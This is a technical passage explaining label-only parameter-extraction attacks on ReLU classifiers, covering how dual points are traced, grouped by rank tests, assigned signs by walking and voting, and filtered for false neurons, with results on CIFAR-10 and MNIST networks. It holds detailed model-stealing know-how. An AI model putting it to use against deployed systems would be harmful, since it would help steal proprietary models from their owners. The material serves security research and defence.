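A neuron with unequal output weights can also go undetected if no visible boundary crosses its critical hyperplane. In the model with three strips, let a hidden neuron compute max(x₁, 0) and subtract half of this from f₂. The neuron switches at x₁ = 0, in the middle of class 2, and moves the boundary between classes 2 and 3 from x₁ = 1 to x₁ = 2/3. A copy without the neuron gives exactly the same labels if its third logit is x₁ − 2/3. Unlike a neuron that is always off, this one changes the original's predictions, but the attacker cannot distinguish its effect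 from that of a different output bias.

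## An attack that follows the boundary between any number of classes

Inside a ReLU cell the decision boundary is flat, and it bends where a neuron switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues' Eurocrypt 2025 attack relies on this fact and works for any number of classes. Unlike the 2024 attack, it does not search for cells where one particular neuron is the only active one in its layer. The attacker traces the boundary, records the points where it bends, and works out which of them come from the same neuron. Each of these points is a dual point, because it lies on both the decision boundary and a neuron's critical hyperplane.

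With three inputs, the input space can be pictured as a room, with x₃ as the height. A neuron's critical hyperplane is an upright wall that the attacker cannot detect directly. The decision boundary is a flat sheet that creases where it passes through the wall. The attacker can trace the sheet to find the crease, which is a line in the wall. The wall could still rotate about that line, but a second crease at a different angle fixes its position.

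An invented example with three inputs and three classes puts numbers on this picture. In the region of interest, only one neuron switches. It is h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 2, 0), the first neuron of the 2-2-3 network, with a third input that it ignores. The logits are

f₁ = x₃ − x₁ + h₁, f₂ = x₃ − 1 − h₁, f₃ = 0

and the wall is the plane x₁ + x₂ = 2.

### Finding a bend

The attacker finds a dual point in five steps:

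1. Search between two inputs with different labels for a boundary point.
2. Take a small step from it in a random direction, then search again for the boundary. The two boundary points give a direction that lies in the flat piece.
3. Follow that direction until the boundary is no longer there.
4. Search for the boundary again just beyond the bend.
5. Measure the normal, which is the direction perpendicular to the boundary, on both sides of the bend.

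The description of step 2 covers only the case where the new point has one of the two original labels. With more than two classes, the point could have a third label, but a smaller step makes this unlikely.

Suppose the attacker starts at (−1, 0, −1), where classes 1 and 3 meet, and moves in the direction (1, 2, 1). Up to (0, 2, 0), inputs just above the path have label 1 and inputs just below it have label 3. At (0.1, 2.2, 0.1), the label is 1 on both sides because f₁ has risen to 0.3. The attacker then lowers x₃ and finds the boundary again at (0.1, 2.2, −0.2).

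The normals come from the same detours as in the 2024 attack. Before the bend the normal is (−1, 0, 1), and after it the normal is (0, 1, 1). The two flat pieces therefore lie on the planes

x₃ = x₁ and x₂ + x₃ = 2

The path meets the second plane at the dual point, (0, 2, 0). The attacker can compute this point from the two planes and doesn't need to query it.

### From a crease to a wall

The two planes intersect in the line through (0, 2, 0) with direction (1, −1, 1). Every point on this line satisfies x₁ + x₂ = 2, so the line lies in the critical hyperplane. It is the dual space, the flat set where the boundary meets the critical hyperplane. The attacker can find it without knowing the critical hyperplane, by intersecting the two pieces of boundary.

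In general, a network with d₀ inputs has dual spaces with d₀ − 2 dimensions. For a photograph with 3,072 values, one dual point gives 3,070 of the 3,071 dimensions of a first-layer neuron's critical hyperplane. A second dual space of the same neuron normally gives the missing dimension.

The same wall creases the boundary of every pair of classes in the example:

| Classes | Boundary where h₁ is inactive | Boundary where h₁ is active | Dual point | Direction of the dual space |
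|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | x₃ = x₁ | x₂ + x₃ = 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (1, −1, 1) |
| 2 and 3 | x₃ = 1 | x₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (2, 0, 1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | x₁ = 1 | x₁ + 2x₂ = 3 | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 0, 1) |

The first two rows are enough to recover the neuron. Only multiples of (1, 1, 0) are perpendicular to both directions, so (1, 1, 0) is the signature. Putting the point (0, 2, 0) into x₁ + x₂ + b = 0 gives the bias b = −2.

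### Testing whether two bends share a neuron

The attacker doesn't know in advance which dual spaces lie in the same hyperplane. To test two of them, the attacker collects their directions and the vector from one dual point to the other, then computes the rank, the number of independent directions among them. If both dual spaces lie in one hyperplane, the rank is less than the number of inputs.

For the first two rows of the table, the vectors are (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 1). The third is the sum of the other two, so the rank is 2 and the pair passes. Suppose another neuron switches at x₂ = −3 and bends the boundary between classes 2 and 3 at (2, −3, 1). Its dual space has the direction (1, 0, 0), and the vector from (0, 2, 0) to the new dual point is (2, −5, 1). These two vectors and (1, −1, 1) have rank 3, so the attacker concludes that a different neuron caused this bend.

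The test by Carlini and colleagues compares the dual spaces, and Ito and colleagues explicitly add the vector between the dual points. This vector is essential in three dimensions, where two directions have rank at most 2. With 3,072 inputs, the directions alone are normally enough to distinguish the cases, since they have rank 3,071 for the same first-layer neuron and 3,072 for different ones.

Rounding errors make the rank hard to compute exactly. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute singular values, which measure how far a set of vectors extends in each independent direction, and treat very small ones as zero. They estimate that two unrelated dual points have around a one in a million chance of passing by accident. A million dual points form about 500 billion pairs, so at that rate about 500,000 pairs would pass wrongly. The attacker therefore looks for groups in which every pair passes.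 In the experiments, checking triples of dual points removed all the false matches.

### Moving to the next layer

Once the attacker knows the weights, biases and signs of the first layer, they can compute its output at any input. They discard every dual point at which a first-layer neuron's sum is zero, because that neuron causes the bend. They then pass the remaining dual points and dual spaces through the recovered layer and apply the same test. Each second-layer neuron's critical hyperplane is flat in this new space, although it bends in the original input space.

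Inactive neurons complicate the test because they output zero. If a neuron in the previous layer is inactive at both dual points, its coordinate gives no information, so the attacker compares the rank with the number of neurons active at one or both points. For example, if half of 256 neurons are active at each point, independently of the other point, about 192 are active at one or both. With 192 active, the two dual spaces together have rank 191 if they share a neuron and normally 192 if they don't.

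As in attacks on logits, inactive neurons output zero and hide some of the weights, so the attacker needs several dual points at which different neurons are active. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the layer's width. If each of 256 neurons were active half the time, 15 dual points would leave less than a 1% chance of missing any weight. In trained networks, however, some neurons are almost always inactive, and the attacker may have to collect a huge number of dual points to find any at which those neurons are active.

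Working layer by layer avoids the step that took the most computation in the 2024 attack, guessing which neurons are active at each boundary point. The attacker can compute the active neurons in every layer already recovered and doesn't need to know them for later layers.

### Why any pair of classes will do

All classes share the hidden neurons, so changing the class pair changes only how strongly a neuron bends the boundary. In the example, h₁ enters f₁ − f₃ with factor 1, f₂ − f₃ with factor −1 and f₁ − f₂ with factor 2. The three creases have different angles, but all lie in the same wall. The attacker can mix dual points from all the pairs without knowing the factors, provided that each neuron has a nonzero factor for at least one pair through which it could be seen.

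This also avoids the extra sign guesses and the larger system of bias equations that the 2024 attack would need for several outputs. The attacker never needs the constant that varies between class pairs, and finds each hidden neuron's bias from the position of that neuron's critical hyperplane.

Extra classes can even make a signature easier to find. If the example had only classes 2 and 3, the boundary would cross the wall in a single line, which would not determine the wall's orientation. The attacker would have to find the same neuron again in a part of input space where other neurons are in a different state. With three classes, the same small region contains three creases at different angles. This advantage follows from the geometry and is not a result from the paper.

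The attack still needs enough bends from a neuron to recover it. The 2-2-3 network has two inputs, so each critical hyperplane is a line and each dual space is a single point. The boundary crosses each of the two lines once, at (4/3, 4/3) and (5/2, −1/2). One point doesn't determine a line, so this attack could not recover either neuron, although both bend the boundary.

The attacker also has to recognise bends in the boundary that no neuron caused. These occur where three classes meet, because the class on one side of the boundary changes there.

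### Finding the active side

Carlini and colleagues adapt the neuron wiggle to find a neuron's sign. Labels don't show how much the logits change, so the attacker compares distances instead. The attacker starts at a dual point and walks away from the wall on each side, staying on the decision boundary, until a neuron in a later layer switches and the boundary bends again.

The target neuron affects the later layers only on its active side, so the sums of later neurons should change faster there and one of them should switch sooner. The side with the shorter walk is therefore probably the active one.

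The expected difference in speed comes from a rough estimate. Suppose that the layer has d neurons and that a small step changes the target neuron's sum by ε and every other neuron's sum by about ε/√d, up or down. The total change in the layer, measured as the length of the vector of changes, is

- √(ε² + (d − 1)ε²/d) ≈ √2 × ε on the active side
- √((d − 1)ε²/d) ≈ ε on the inactive side

The estimated ratio is about 1.4 whatever the layer's width, but Carlini and colleagues measured about 1.2 in their experiments. Under the same formula, a ratio of 1.2 means that the other neurons' squared changes add up to about 2.3ε² instead of ε², so the attacker has less control over the target neuron than the estimate assumes.

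A single comparison can easily be wrong, because the later neuron that switches first is often a different one on each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first to switch on the active side starts at −1.2 and rises by 0.6 per unit of distance, so it switches after 2 units. If the first to switch on the other side starts at −1.2 and rises by 0.5 per unit, it switches after 2.4 units, and the attacker picks the correct side. If it starts at −0.8 instead, it switches after 1.6 units, and the attacker picks the wrong side.

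The walk may also cross the critical hyperplane of a neuron in an earlier layer or in the target neuron's own layer. The attacker already knows these hyperplanes, so they can recognise the resulting bend in the boundary. They measure the boundary's new normal and continue, adding up the distance. If the walk keeps crossing the hyperplanes of the same known neurons, they discard the dual point. The last hidden layer has no later neurons, so for that layer they measure the distance to the boundary of another class instead.

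### Counting the votes

Each dual point gives one vote for the side with the shorter walk, and the majority decides the sign. The votes can come from different class pairs, because each one compares two distances measured from the same dual point. To decide how many votes are enough, Carlini and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a random share strays from its expected value:

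N ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

Here δ is the amount by which the winning side's share exceeds one half, and α is the largest acceptable probability that pure chance would produce such a lead. For α = 1%, the approximate numbers are:

| Share of votes for the winning side | Votes needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1,000 |
| 65% | 100 |
| 100% | 10 |

The attacker decides each neuron's sign separately, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of neurons.

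### The ten-class photograph network

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on the 3072-256-256-256-64-10 network trained on CIFAR-10. It has 832 hidden neurons and classifies 52% of test photographs correctly, which is close to the usual level for fully connected ReLU networks on this dataset.

Recovering the signatures took about 16 hours on a machine with 256 processor cores plus graphics processors. The recovered weights were usually accurate to 18 bits or more, an error of about one part in 260,000. A few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could require millions.

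The layers therefore vary greatly in difficulty. The first hidden layer is the easiest to recover, and it holds 786,688 of the network's 935,370 parameters, or 84%. The total is high largely because the photographs are large, as was also true of the 100,000-parameter networks of 2024. Recovering the three deeper hidden layers, which have 576 neurons in total, is a better measure of progress.

The sign test took another 8.5 hours or so and gave the correct sign for every neuron:

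| Hidden layer | Correct signs | Change in the layer, active side ÷ inactive side | How often later neurons changed faster on the active side | Dual points per neuron | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 of 256 | infinite | 100% | 100 | 100% |
| 2 | 256 of 256 | 1.20 | 96% | 1,142 | 86.3% |
| 3 | 256 of 256 | 1.21 | 82% | 1,275 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 64 of 64 | 3.2 | 100% | 876 | 98.2% |

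The ratio is infinite in the first layer because the attacker has 3,072 inputs and only 256 neurons to control, so they can move one neuron's sum without changing the others. The fourth layer is also favourable, probably because it has only 64 neurons and receives 256 inputs.

The second and third layers were the hardest test. For their most difficult neurons, later neurons changed faster on the active side only 64% and 59% of the time, respectively. In the first run, 13 neurons in these two layers finished with less than 75% confidence, and Carlini and colleagues reran the test for them with new inputs. The lowest final confidence in the second layer was still only 86.3%, which, by the formula above, corresponds to a majority of about 53% if there were 1,000 votes.

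Average confidence was 99.4% in the second layer and 99.5% in the third. If these figures were the probabilities that each sign is correct, about three of the 512 neurons would have the wrong sign on average. None did, but a real attacker couldn't have known this from the votes, and a single wrong sign corrupts the input to every later layer.

Ito and colleagues tested the same walking method on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained on MNIST. They used only 50 dual points per neuron, far below the recommended number for these layers:

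| Hidden layer | Correct signs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 105 of 128 | 82% |
| 3 | 85 of 128 | 66% |
| 4 | 80 of 128 | 63% |
| 5 | 67 of 126 | 53% |

None of these decisions reached high confidence, which is consistent with the earlier finding that the method needs hundreds of votes or more. The result also suggests that the last hidden layer is not easy in general, since the method did little better than guessing in this network, where that layer is as wide as the one before it.

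### What came from inside the network

The CIFAR-10 experiment was a white-box test, meaning that Carlini and colleagues read some quantities from inside the network that a real attacker would have to obtain through queries. They made four simplifications:

- **Normals.** They calculated the boundary's normals from the network's weights instead of searching for them with labels.
- **Grouping.** The 16 hours exclude the time needed to compare all the dual points and group them by neuron. They checked separately that the grouping works.
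- **Earlier layers.** When they attacked a layer, they assumed that all the layers before it had been recovered perfectly.
- **Signs.** The sign test started with dual points and normals already supplied. Ito and colleagues add that it detected switches from the neurons' internal states, without error.

Carlini and colleagues describe the saving from the first simplification as a constant factor, which is correct for a fixed input size, but the factor is large. With 3,072 inputs, finding one normal takes 3,071 searches. At about 47 queries per search, finding the two normals at a dual point takes about 290,000 queries, and a million dual points would take about 290 billion. This estimate is not from the paper.

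The grouping would also be slow. Carlini and colleagues say that a simple implementation would need weeks for a million dual points. According to Chen and colleagues (2026), the number of operations is proportional to n² × d³ for n dual points, where d is the dimension of the space in which the attacker compares them. With a million points and d = 256, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. A machine that performs ten trillion operations per second would need almost three weeks, which agrees with the estimate by Carlini and colleagues.

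The experiment shows that each layer can be recovered when the previous ones are exact, but it doesn't measure how errors build up over four layers. In a real attack, small errors in the first layer distort every dual space that the attacker passes on to the second, and the rank test has to distinguish a very small singular value from zero.

Carlini and colleagues left a full attack using only labels for future work. According to Ito and colleagues, a later revision of the paper adds such an attack for a small artificial network, but its CIFAR-10 tests are still white-box. In 2025, Ito and colleagues had also questioned whether the complexity is always polynomial, because some neurons almost never switch.

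The paper's conclusion refers to extracting all of the roughly one million parameters, but its procedure leaves out the 650 in the output layer. Canales-Martínez and Santos later filled this gap.

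## Bends and false neurons caused by other classes

Where only two classes meet, the decision boundary bends only if a neuron switches. A third class can also bend the boundary by replacing one of the two, and an attacker who treats every bend as a neuron will record one that doesn't exist. Extra classes help the attacker elsewhere, most clearly in the last hidden layer. Examples and derivations below without a cited source are original.

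### Three-way ties

The earlier linear classifier f₁ = 2x₁, f₂ = x₂, f₃ = 0 has no hidden neurons, yet its boundary bends. Suppose the attacker starts at (0, −1), on the boundary between classes 1 and 3, and walks up the line x₁ = 0. Until the attacker reaches the origin, inputs just to the right have label 1 and inputs just to the left have label 3. At (0, 0.1) the logits are 0, 0.1 and 0, so the label is 2 on both sides. The attacker searches to the right and finds the boundary again at (0.05, 0.1), on the line x₂ = 2x₁. The normal has changed from (1, 0) to (2, −1), as it might at a dual point.

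Carlini and colleagues write that the boundary can change direction only where a neuron switches, and Ito and colleagues described bends the same way in 2025. This description is exact for two classes. For three or more, Carlini and colleagues say in a footnote that their brief description leaves out the "rare locations" where three or more logits tie.

These locations are rare only in the sense that dual points are. Three logits are equal where two equations hold, so with d₀ inputs a three-way tie normally fills a flat set of d₀ − 2 dimensions, the same number as a dual space. An attacker who walks along the boundary will therefore meet both. In the 2-2-3 network, one of the three places where the boundary changes direction is the three-way tie at (2, 1). Three-way ties probably make up a much smaller share of these places in a network with hundreds of hidden neurons.

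Three-way ties can even pass the rank test. Take four classes and three inputs, again with no hidden neurons:

f₁ = x₁, f₂ = x₂, f₃ = x₃, f₄ = 0

| Classes that tie | Boundary before and after the bend | Recorded point | Direction of the false dual space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1–3, then 2–3 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1–4, then 2–4 | (0, 0, −1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The vector between the two points, (1, 1, 2), is the sum of the two directions, so the rank is 2 and the pair passes. The attacker recovers the signature (1, −1, 0) with bias 0. This "neuron" switches at the plane x₁ = x₂, where the first two logits are equal. Each of the other five class pairs produces a false neuron in the same way, so the attacker would find six neurons in a network that has none.

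The attacker can detect this mistake from the labels. At a real dual point, two logits tie and the others are lower by some margin. Logits vary continuously, so the boundary separates the same two labels just before and just after the bend. At a three-way tie, one of the labels changes, as in the walk above, where the labels go from 1 and 3 to 1 and 2. The attacker already has these labels from the binary searches, so the check needs no extra queries. It must use points close to the bend, or an unrelated third class could make the attacker discard a real dual point.

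A discarded tie is still useful for finding the relative scales in the output layer. Unless the three logits' gradients happen to lie on one line, each pair of the three classes shares a boundary next to the tie, which gives the attacker one of the triangles that fix those scales.

### The last hidden layer

The last hidden layer has no later neurons to end the sign test's walks, so each walk has to end at another decision boundary. The two logits that define the current boundary stay equal throughout the walk, which ends when a third logit reaches the same value.

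The 2-2-3 network has only one hidden layer, so the method applies to both of its neurons:

| Neuron | Dual point | Classes | Distance to the three-way tie, active side | Inactive side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | (5/2, −1/2) | 2 and 3 | 1.58 | no tie |
| second | (4/3, 4/3) | 1 and 3 | 0.75 | no tie |

Both active-side walks end at (2, 1). On the inactive side, the target neuron outputs zero and the other neuron's output stays constant along the boundary, so no logit changes and the third never reaches the other two. The shorter walk correctly identifies the active side. In a larger network, the other neurons change the logits on both sides, so the two sides differ less clearly.

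If the 2-2-3 network had only classes 2 and 3, it would have no third logit, so the active-side walk from (5/2, −1/2) would pass straight through (2, 1) and bend at (7/4, 7/4), where the second neuron switches. The attacker already knows that neuron's critical hyperplane and would ignore the bend. Neither walk would meet anything else, so the attacker would have no distances to compare. The same is true of the last hidden layer in any single-output network. This is the only step of the 2025 attack that needs at least three classes.

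Newer sign tests remove that need. Ito and colleagues (2026) and *Normal Alignment* compare the neuron's signature with the boundary's normals on the two sides of a dual point. Those normals also exist when there are only two classes.

With m classes, m − 2 other logits can end the walk, or eight in a ten-class network. This is far fewer than the later neurons available in most layers. Carlini and colleagues report that walks in their last hidden layer were very likely to cross the critical hyperplanes of neurons in the same or earlier layers. They still recovered every sign, but Ito and colleagues did little better than guessing in their wider network, which shows that the test is not reliable just because a third class makes it possible.

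Three-way ties also occur on walks for earlier layers. The written procedure counts any bend that no known neuron explains as a switch in a later layer, so it would count a three-way tie as one too. This probably does little harm, because the target neuron's output affects how soon a third logit ties with the other two, much as it affects later neurons. The question didn't arise in the photograph experiment, which detected switches from inside the network.

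### False neurons from the next layer

A bend from a real neuron can still lead to a false signature if the attacker groups it wrongly. Ito and colleagues (2026) show that two dual spaces can pass the rank test without belonging to any neuron in the layer under attack.

Let z be the input to the layer under attack, and suppose that neuron k in the next layer causes two bends. If the same neurons of the attacked layer are active at both dual points, the sum of neuron k is the same affine function of z at both. Its zero set is a hyperplane that contains both dual spaces, so the two spaces pass the test. The recovered "signature" is then a mixture of several neurons' weights. This problem occurs regardless of the class pairs, and it also affects attacks on logits.

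With labels, the two dual spaces can pass even if a neuron j of the attacked layer is active at one dual point and inactive at the other. This time they must come from the same class pair, and all other neurons from the attacked layer onwards, apart from k, must be in the same state at both points. Let hⱼ be the output of neuron j. Write A(z) for the part of neuron k's sum that doesn't come from j, and D(z) for the corresponding part of the logit difference, taken on the side where k is inactive. A dual point satisfies two equations:

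A(z) + u × hⱼ = 0 and D(z) + β × hⱼ = 0

Here u is the weight from j to k, and β is the factor by which hⱼ enters the logit difference. Multiplying the first equation by β and the second by u, then subtracting, gives

β × A(z) − u × D(z) = 0

This equation no longer contains the output hⱼ, so it holds at both dual points. Since A and D are affine, it describes a single hyperplane, and both dual spaces lie in it.

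An example with three inputs has the first-layer neuron h = max(x₁, 0) and the second-layer neuron k = max(x₂ + h, 0). The inputs x₂ and x₃ pass through other neurons that stay active in the region of interest. The logits are

f₁ = x₃ + 2h + k, f₂ = 0, f₃ = 2x₃ + 2h + k − 5

Neuron k bends the boundary between classes 1 and 2 at (−1, 0, 0), where h is inactive, and at (1, −1, −2), where h is active. The two dual spaces have directions (1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, −2), and the vector between the points is their sum. These three vectors have rank 2, so an attacker working on the first layer accepts the pair. With u = 1, β = 2, A = x₂ and D = x₃, the false neuron switches on the plane 2x₂ − x₃ = 0, where neither real neuron switches.

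To detect such cases, Ito and colleagues check whether the candidate also bends the boundary somewhere new. A real neuron of the attacked layer should normally bend the boundary wherever the two meet, including at places not used to recover it. They take dual points that they did not use for the candidate and compute the distance from each, along the neighbouring piece of boundary, to the candidate's hyperplane. Starting with the nearest points, since a short path is less likely to cross other neurons, they follow the boundary to the hyperplane and check whether it bends there.

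Whether a test exposes a false neuron depends on where it is done. On the pieces between classes 1 and 2 in the example, D + βhⱼ is zero wherever k is inactive, so the false hyperplane meets those pieces only where k really switches. A test there would find a bend and confirm the false neuron. The boundary between classes 1 and 3 is the plane x₃ = 5, which crosses the false hyperplane at x₂ = 5/2 without bending, so a test there exposes the false neuron.

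But the plane x₃ = 5 doesn't bend at x₁ = 0 either, although h is a real neuron and switches there. The factor of h is 2 for both class 1 and class 3, so h cancels in their difference. An attacker who rejected a candidate after one crossing without a bend could discard a real neuron. Checking crossings from several class pairs makes that error less likely.

### False neurons from the boundary itself

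Every dual space lies in the decision boundary, so two bends at the edges of the same flat piece of boundary always lie in one hyperplane. The rank test therefore accepts the pair even when the bends come from unrelated neurons, and it returns the normal of the boundary as their signature. The logit difference fᵢ − fₖ is the same affine function of z at both dual points, and both dual spaces lie where it is zero.

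In the three-input example from the previous section, the wall x₁ + x₂ = 2 bends the boundary between classes 2 and 3 at (2, 0, 1), and another neuron bends it at (2, −3, 1). The rank test correctly separated the second point from the wall's dual point on the boundary between classes 1 and 3, but it wrongly matches the second point with (2, 0, 1). The dual spaces have directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), the vector between the points is (0, −3, 0), and all three are parallel to the plane x₃ = 1. The attacker therefore recovers the signature (0, 0, 1), which belongs to neither neuron.

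Checking triples of dual points doesn't help here, although it removed the false matches in Carlini and colleagues' experiments. It catches accidental errors because they rarely affect three pairs at once, but dual points around one piece of boundary will all agree with one another, however many are checked.

Ito and colleagues find that the problem is worse in deeper layers. Even random inputs may produce only a few patterns of active neurons in the layers that follow, so the boundary has fewer, larger flat pieces in the input space of a deep layer. Many dual points then share a piece, but their measured normals in the original input space can still differ because different neurons are active in the earlier layers.

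In Ito and colleagues' filter, the attacker goes through every dual point in a candidate's group, translates the candidate signature back to the input space through the recovered layers, and checks whether it is parallel to one of the two normals measured there. A cosine of at least 0.97 counts as parallel. The filter rejects the group if more than 99% of its points match. Ito and colleagues chose both thresholds because they gave the best experimental results. In the example, the candidate (0, 0, 1) is one of the measured normals at both points, so the filter rejects it.

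A real neuron could fail this test if it were the only active neuron in its layer at nearly all of its dual points. The boundary's normal on the neuron's active side would then be parallel to the neuron's signature. The 2024 attack searched for such points.

Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness and offer two remedies. The first is to look for nearly identical normals before trusting a rank test. The second replaces the rank test with an estimate of the signature from each dual point alone, which the attacker gets by taking one normal and removing its component along the other. At (2, 0, 1) the normals are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and removing the first from the second leaves (1, 1, 0), the wall's true signature. The attacker doesn't know which side is active, so they compute the estimate both ways and look for the best match between dual points.

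The estimate is exact here because the wall's signature happens to be perpendicular to the normal on the inactive side. In general it is approximate, and it works best in wide layers. The average error in direction was about seven to eight times as large in a network with hidden layers of 64 neurons as in the wide photograph network. Chen and colleagues used a rank test on the normals for the second and third layers of the narrower network.

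Most of these false neurons don't require a third class:

| Source of the false neuron | Two classes, labels only | Logits visible | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way tie | no | no | compare the label pairs before and after the bend |
| Next-layer neuron, same active neurons in the attacked layer | yes | yes | look for a new bend |
| Next-layer neuron, one neuron of the attacked layer in different states | yes | no | look for a new bend |
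| Shared piece of boundary | yes | no | compare with the measured normals |

Some checks can miss a false neuron that others catch. In the four-class example without hidden neurons, the false signature (1, −1, 0) is parallel to none of the four measured normals, so comparing it with them would not reject it. Four of the five pieces of boundary that reach the false plane x₁ = x₂ from outside also bend there, and only the boundary between classes 3 and 4 crosses it without bending. The attacker should therefore remove three-way ties by their labels before grouping anything.

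Once the ties are gone, extra classes make false matches easier to recognise. A shared piece of boundary belongs to one class pair, so all the dual points in a false group from that piece have the same two labels. A group with several pairs is unlikely to come from a shared piece, since different logit differences are normally zero on different hyperplanes. Mixed labels are therefore evidence for a candidate, and this evidence isn't available for a two-class network. The attacker still can't reject every group with a single pair, because a real neuron may bend only one visible boundary. Mixed labels also don't rule out a next-layer neuron with the same active neurons at every point, because that kind of false match can mix pairs too.

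### More pairs, fewer visits to each

With m classes there are m(m − 1)/2 class pairs, or 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. Each pair that shares a visible boundary may provide another place to detect a hidden neuron. Having more classes also makes it less likely that equal factors hide a neuron completely, because the factors for all classes must be equal. This requires one equality with two classes and nine with ten.

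The number of visible pairs can be far below the maximum. In a linear model with two inputs and m classes, each class occupies one connected region of the plane, and at most 3m − 6 pairs can share an edge. That is 24 of the 45 pairs for ten classes and 2,994 of the 499,500 for a thousand. With three or more inputs, every pair can in principle share a boundary, though some of these boundaries may be tiny.

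If a million dual points were spread evenly across all pairs of classes, an attacker would have about 22,000 per pair with ten classes but only two per pair with a thousand. This matters little for the hidden layers, because the attacker can combine dual points from all pairs. Having more pairs also reduces the risk of false matches from shared pieces, since two randomly chosen dual points seldom come from the same pair.

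The output layer is harder to cover. With 64 neurons in the last hidden layer, ten classes require 584 independent boundary equations, while a thousand require 64,934. Almost every additional class adds 65 unknowns, and only boundary points that involve that class can determine them. If the network predicts a class for one random input in a million, the attacker needs about a million random queries on average to see its label once.

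## How far extraction of ten-class networks has been shown to work

By late 2026, researchers had fully extracted trained ten-class networks from labels alone, but the largest had only 96 hidden neurons. Label-only attacks on larger networks recovered only some of the weights, and tests on an 832-neuron network trained on photographs used some information from inside the network.

### Neurons that almost never switch

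The Eurocrypt 2025 attack can recover a neuron only from points where it switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues expected that neurons which hardly ever switch would be rare. Ito and colleagues examined this assumption in a 2025 paper, later presented at Crypto 2026.

One experiment used 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The inputs were Gaussian noise, in which every value is an independent draw from a normal distribution. In each layer, the experiment measured the lowest rate at which any neuron was on and the lowest rate at which any neuron was off. Both rates fell roughly exponentially with depth, in untrained networks as well as trained ones.

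A neuron that rarely switches between on and off takes many dual points to find. If a neuron is on for a share p of inputs, two random inputs put it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). Ito and colleagues collected a million dual points and found that each neuron's share of them was proportional to this probability. The probability is 1/2 for a neuron that is on half the time, but about two in a million for one that is off for a single input in a million, so the attacker would need about 250,000 times as many dual points to find the second neuron equally often.

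A neuron that is always off does no harm, because it contributes nothing to later layers. A neuron that is always on contributes to every later neuron, and the attacker has no switch from which to learn its weights. Here is an invented example. A layer receives two non-negative numbers, a and b, from the layer before it and has three neurons:

z₁ = max(a − b, 0), z₂ = max(b − 1, 0) and p = max(a + 2b + 1, 0)

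The sum inside p is never below 1, so p is always on. A neuron in the next layer computes max(3z₁ − z₂ + p − 7, 0). It switches at (a, b) = (1.5, 0), where 3z₁ − z₂ is 4.5, and also at (1.75, 1), where 3z₁ − z₂ is 2.25. An attacker who knows z₁ and z₂ but has missed p expects the neuron to switch at one fixed value of 3z₁ − z₂, and can't find any weights for z₁ and z₂ that fit all its switching points.

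Ito and colleagues measured the resulting error by leaving out one always-active neuron in the ninth layer and trying to recover neurons in the tenth. The error in the signatures fell at first as they added dual points, then levelled off. It was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width.

The claim that the attack always takes polynomial time is in doubt because the number of queries depends on the switching frequency of the neuron that switches least, as well as on the number of neurons. That frequency can shrink exponentially as layers are added. The evidence for this decline is a trend in 20-layer networks, which does not prove that it occurs in all networks.

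### Reading a neuron's weights from the next layer

Ito and colleagues' solution is cross-layer extraction, which recovers an always-active neuron through the neurons it feeds. ReLU never changes the output of such a neuron, so the attacker can replace p with a + 2b + 1. In the example, the next neuron then switches where

3z₁ − z₂ + a + 2b − 6 = 0

The attacker can compute all four quantities in this equation. With enough switching points, they recover the coefficients (3, −1, 1, 2) up to scale, and the last two give the direction of p's weights. p's bias is combined with the next neuron's, and the attacker doesn't need to separate them.

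The usual test on pairs of dual points fails here because some equations hold for trivial reasons. For example, z₁ is on at (1.5, 0) and (1.75, 1), so z₁ − a + b is zero at both, regardless of the next neuron. A third switching point, (2, 3), rules out this false solution because z₁ is off there and z₁ − a + b is 1, while the true equation still holds. Ito and colleagues therefore test several dual points together. They look for a combination of the four quantities that stays constant along the dual spaces but, unlike a trivial combination, changes in other directions.

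When a layer has several always-active neurons, the attacker can recover only a mixture of their weights from each neuron in the next layer. The attacker collects at least as many independent mixtures as there are always-active neurons and builds the copy from them, without ReLUs. The copy gives the right outputs as long as the original neurons stay active.

Ito and colleagues tested this on networks trained on MNIST, using dual points from the fifth layer to recover always-active neurons in the fourth:

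| Hidden width | Always-active neurons in layer 4 | Dual spaces needed to recognise a match |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 4 |
| 128 | 2 | 3 |
| 256 | 13 | 3 |

The method found the correct number of always-active neurons at each width. The space spanned by the recovered weights differed from the true one by an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

The same approach works for neurons that switch very rarely, but it introduces a small error. If the copy treats n neurons as always on and m as always off, and each assumption is wrong for at most a fraction ε of inputs, then the copy is correct on at least a fraction 1 − (n + m)ε of inputs. With 100 such neurons and ε equal to one in a million, that is 99.99%. The polynomial claim may therefore still hold for copies that are allowed a few errors, if the attacker can recover everything else.

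These tests supplied the dual points without measurement noise. For this reason, Ito and colleagues call both their attack and the original one "entirely theoretical," and they leave open whether an attacker could extract such networks under realistic noise.

### A label-only attack on an artificial network

A later version of Carlini and colleagues' paper includes a complete attack that uses only labels. According to a 2026 paper by Ito and colleagues, the target was a network with 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs, for a total of 3,498 parameters.

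This network was untrained. Carlini and colleagues made the weight vectors in each hidden layer orthogonal to one another and set the biases so that each hidden neuron was active for about half of the sampled inputs.

Orthogonal weights make signs much easier to find. If two neurons in the same layer have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), a step along the first neuron's weights leaves the second neuron's sum unchanged. If the second neuron had weights (0.6, 0.8) instead, a step of length 1 in the same direction would change its sum by 0.6.

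To use this, the attack first looks for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is on. From such a point, a walk on the target neuron's inactive side changes nothing in the later layers until an earlier neuron switches. If a later neuron switches first, the attacker knows without a majority vote that the walk is on the active side.

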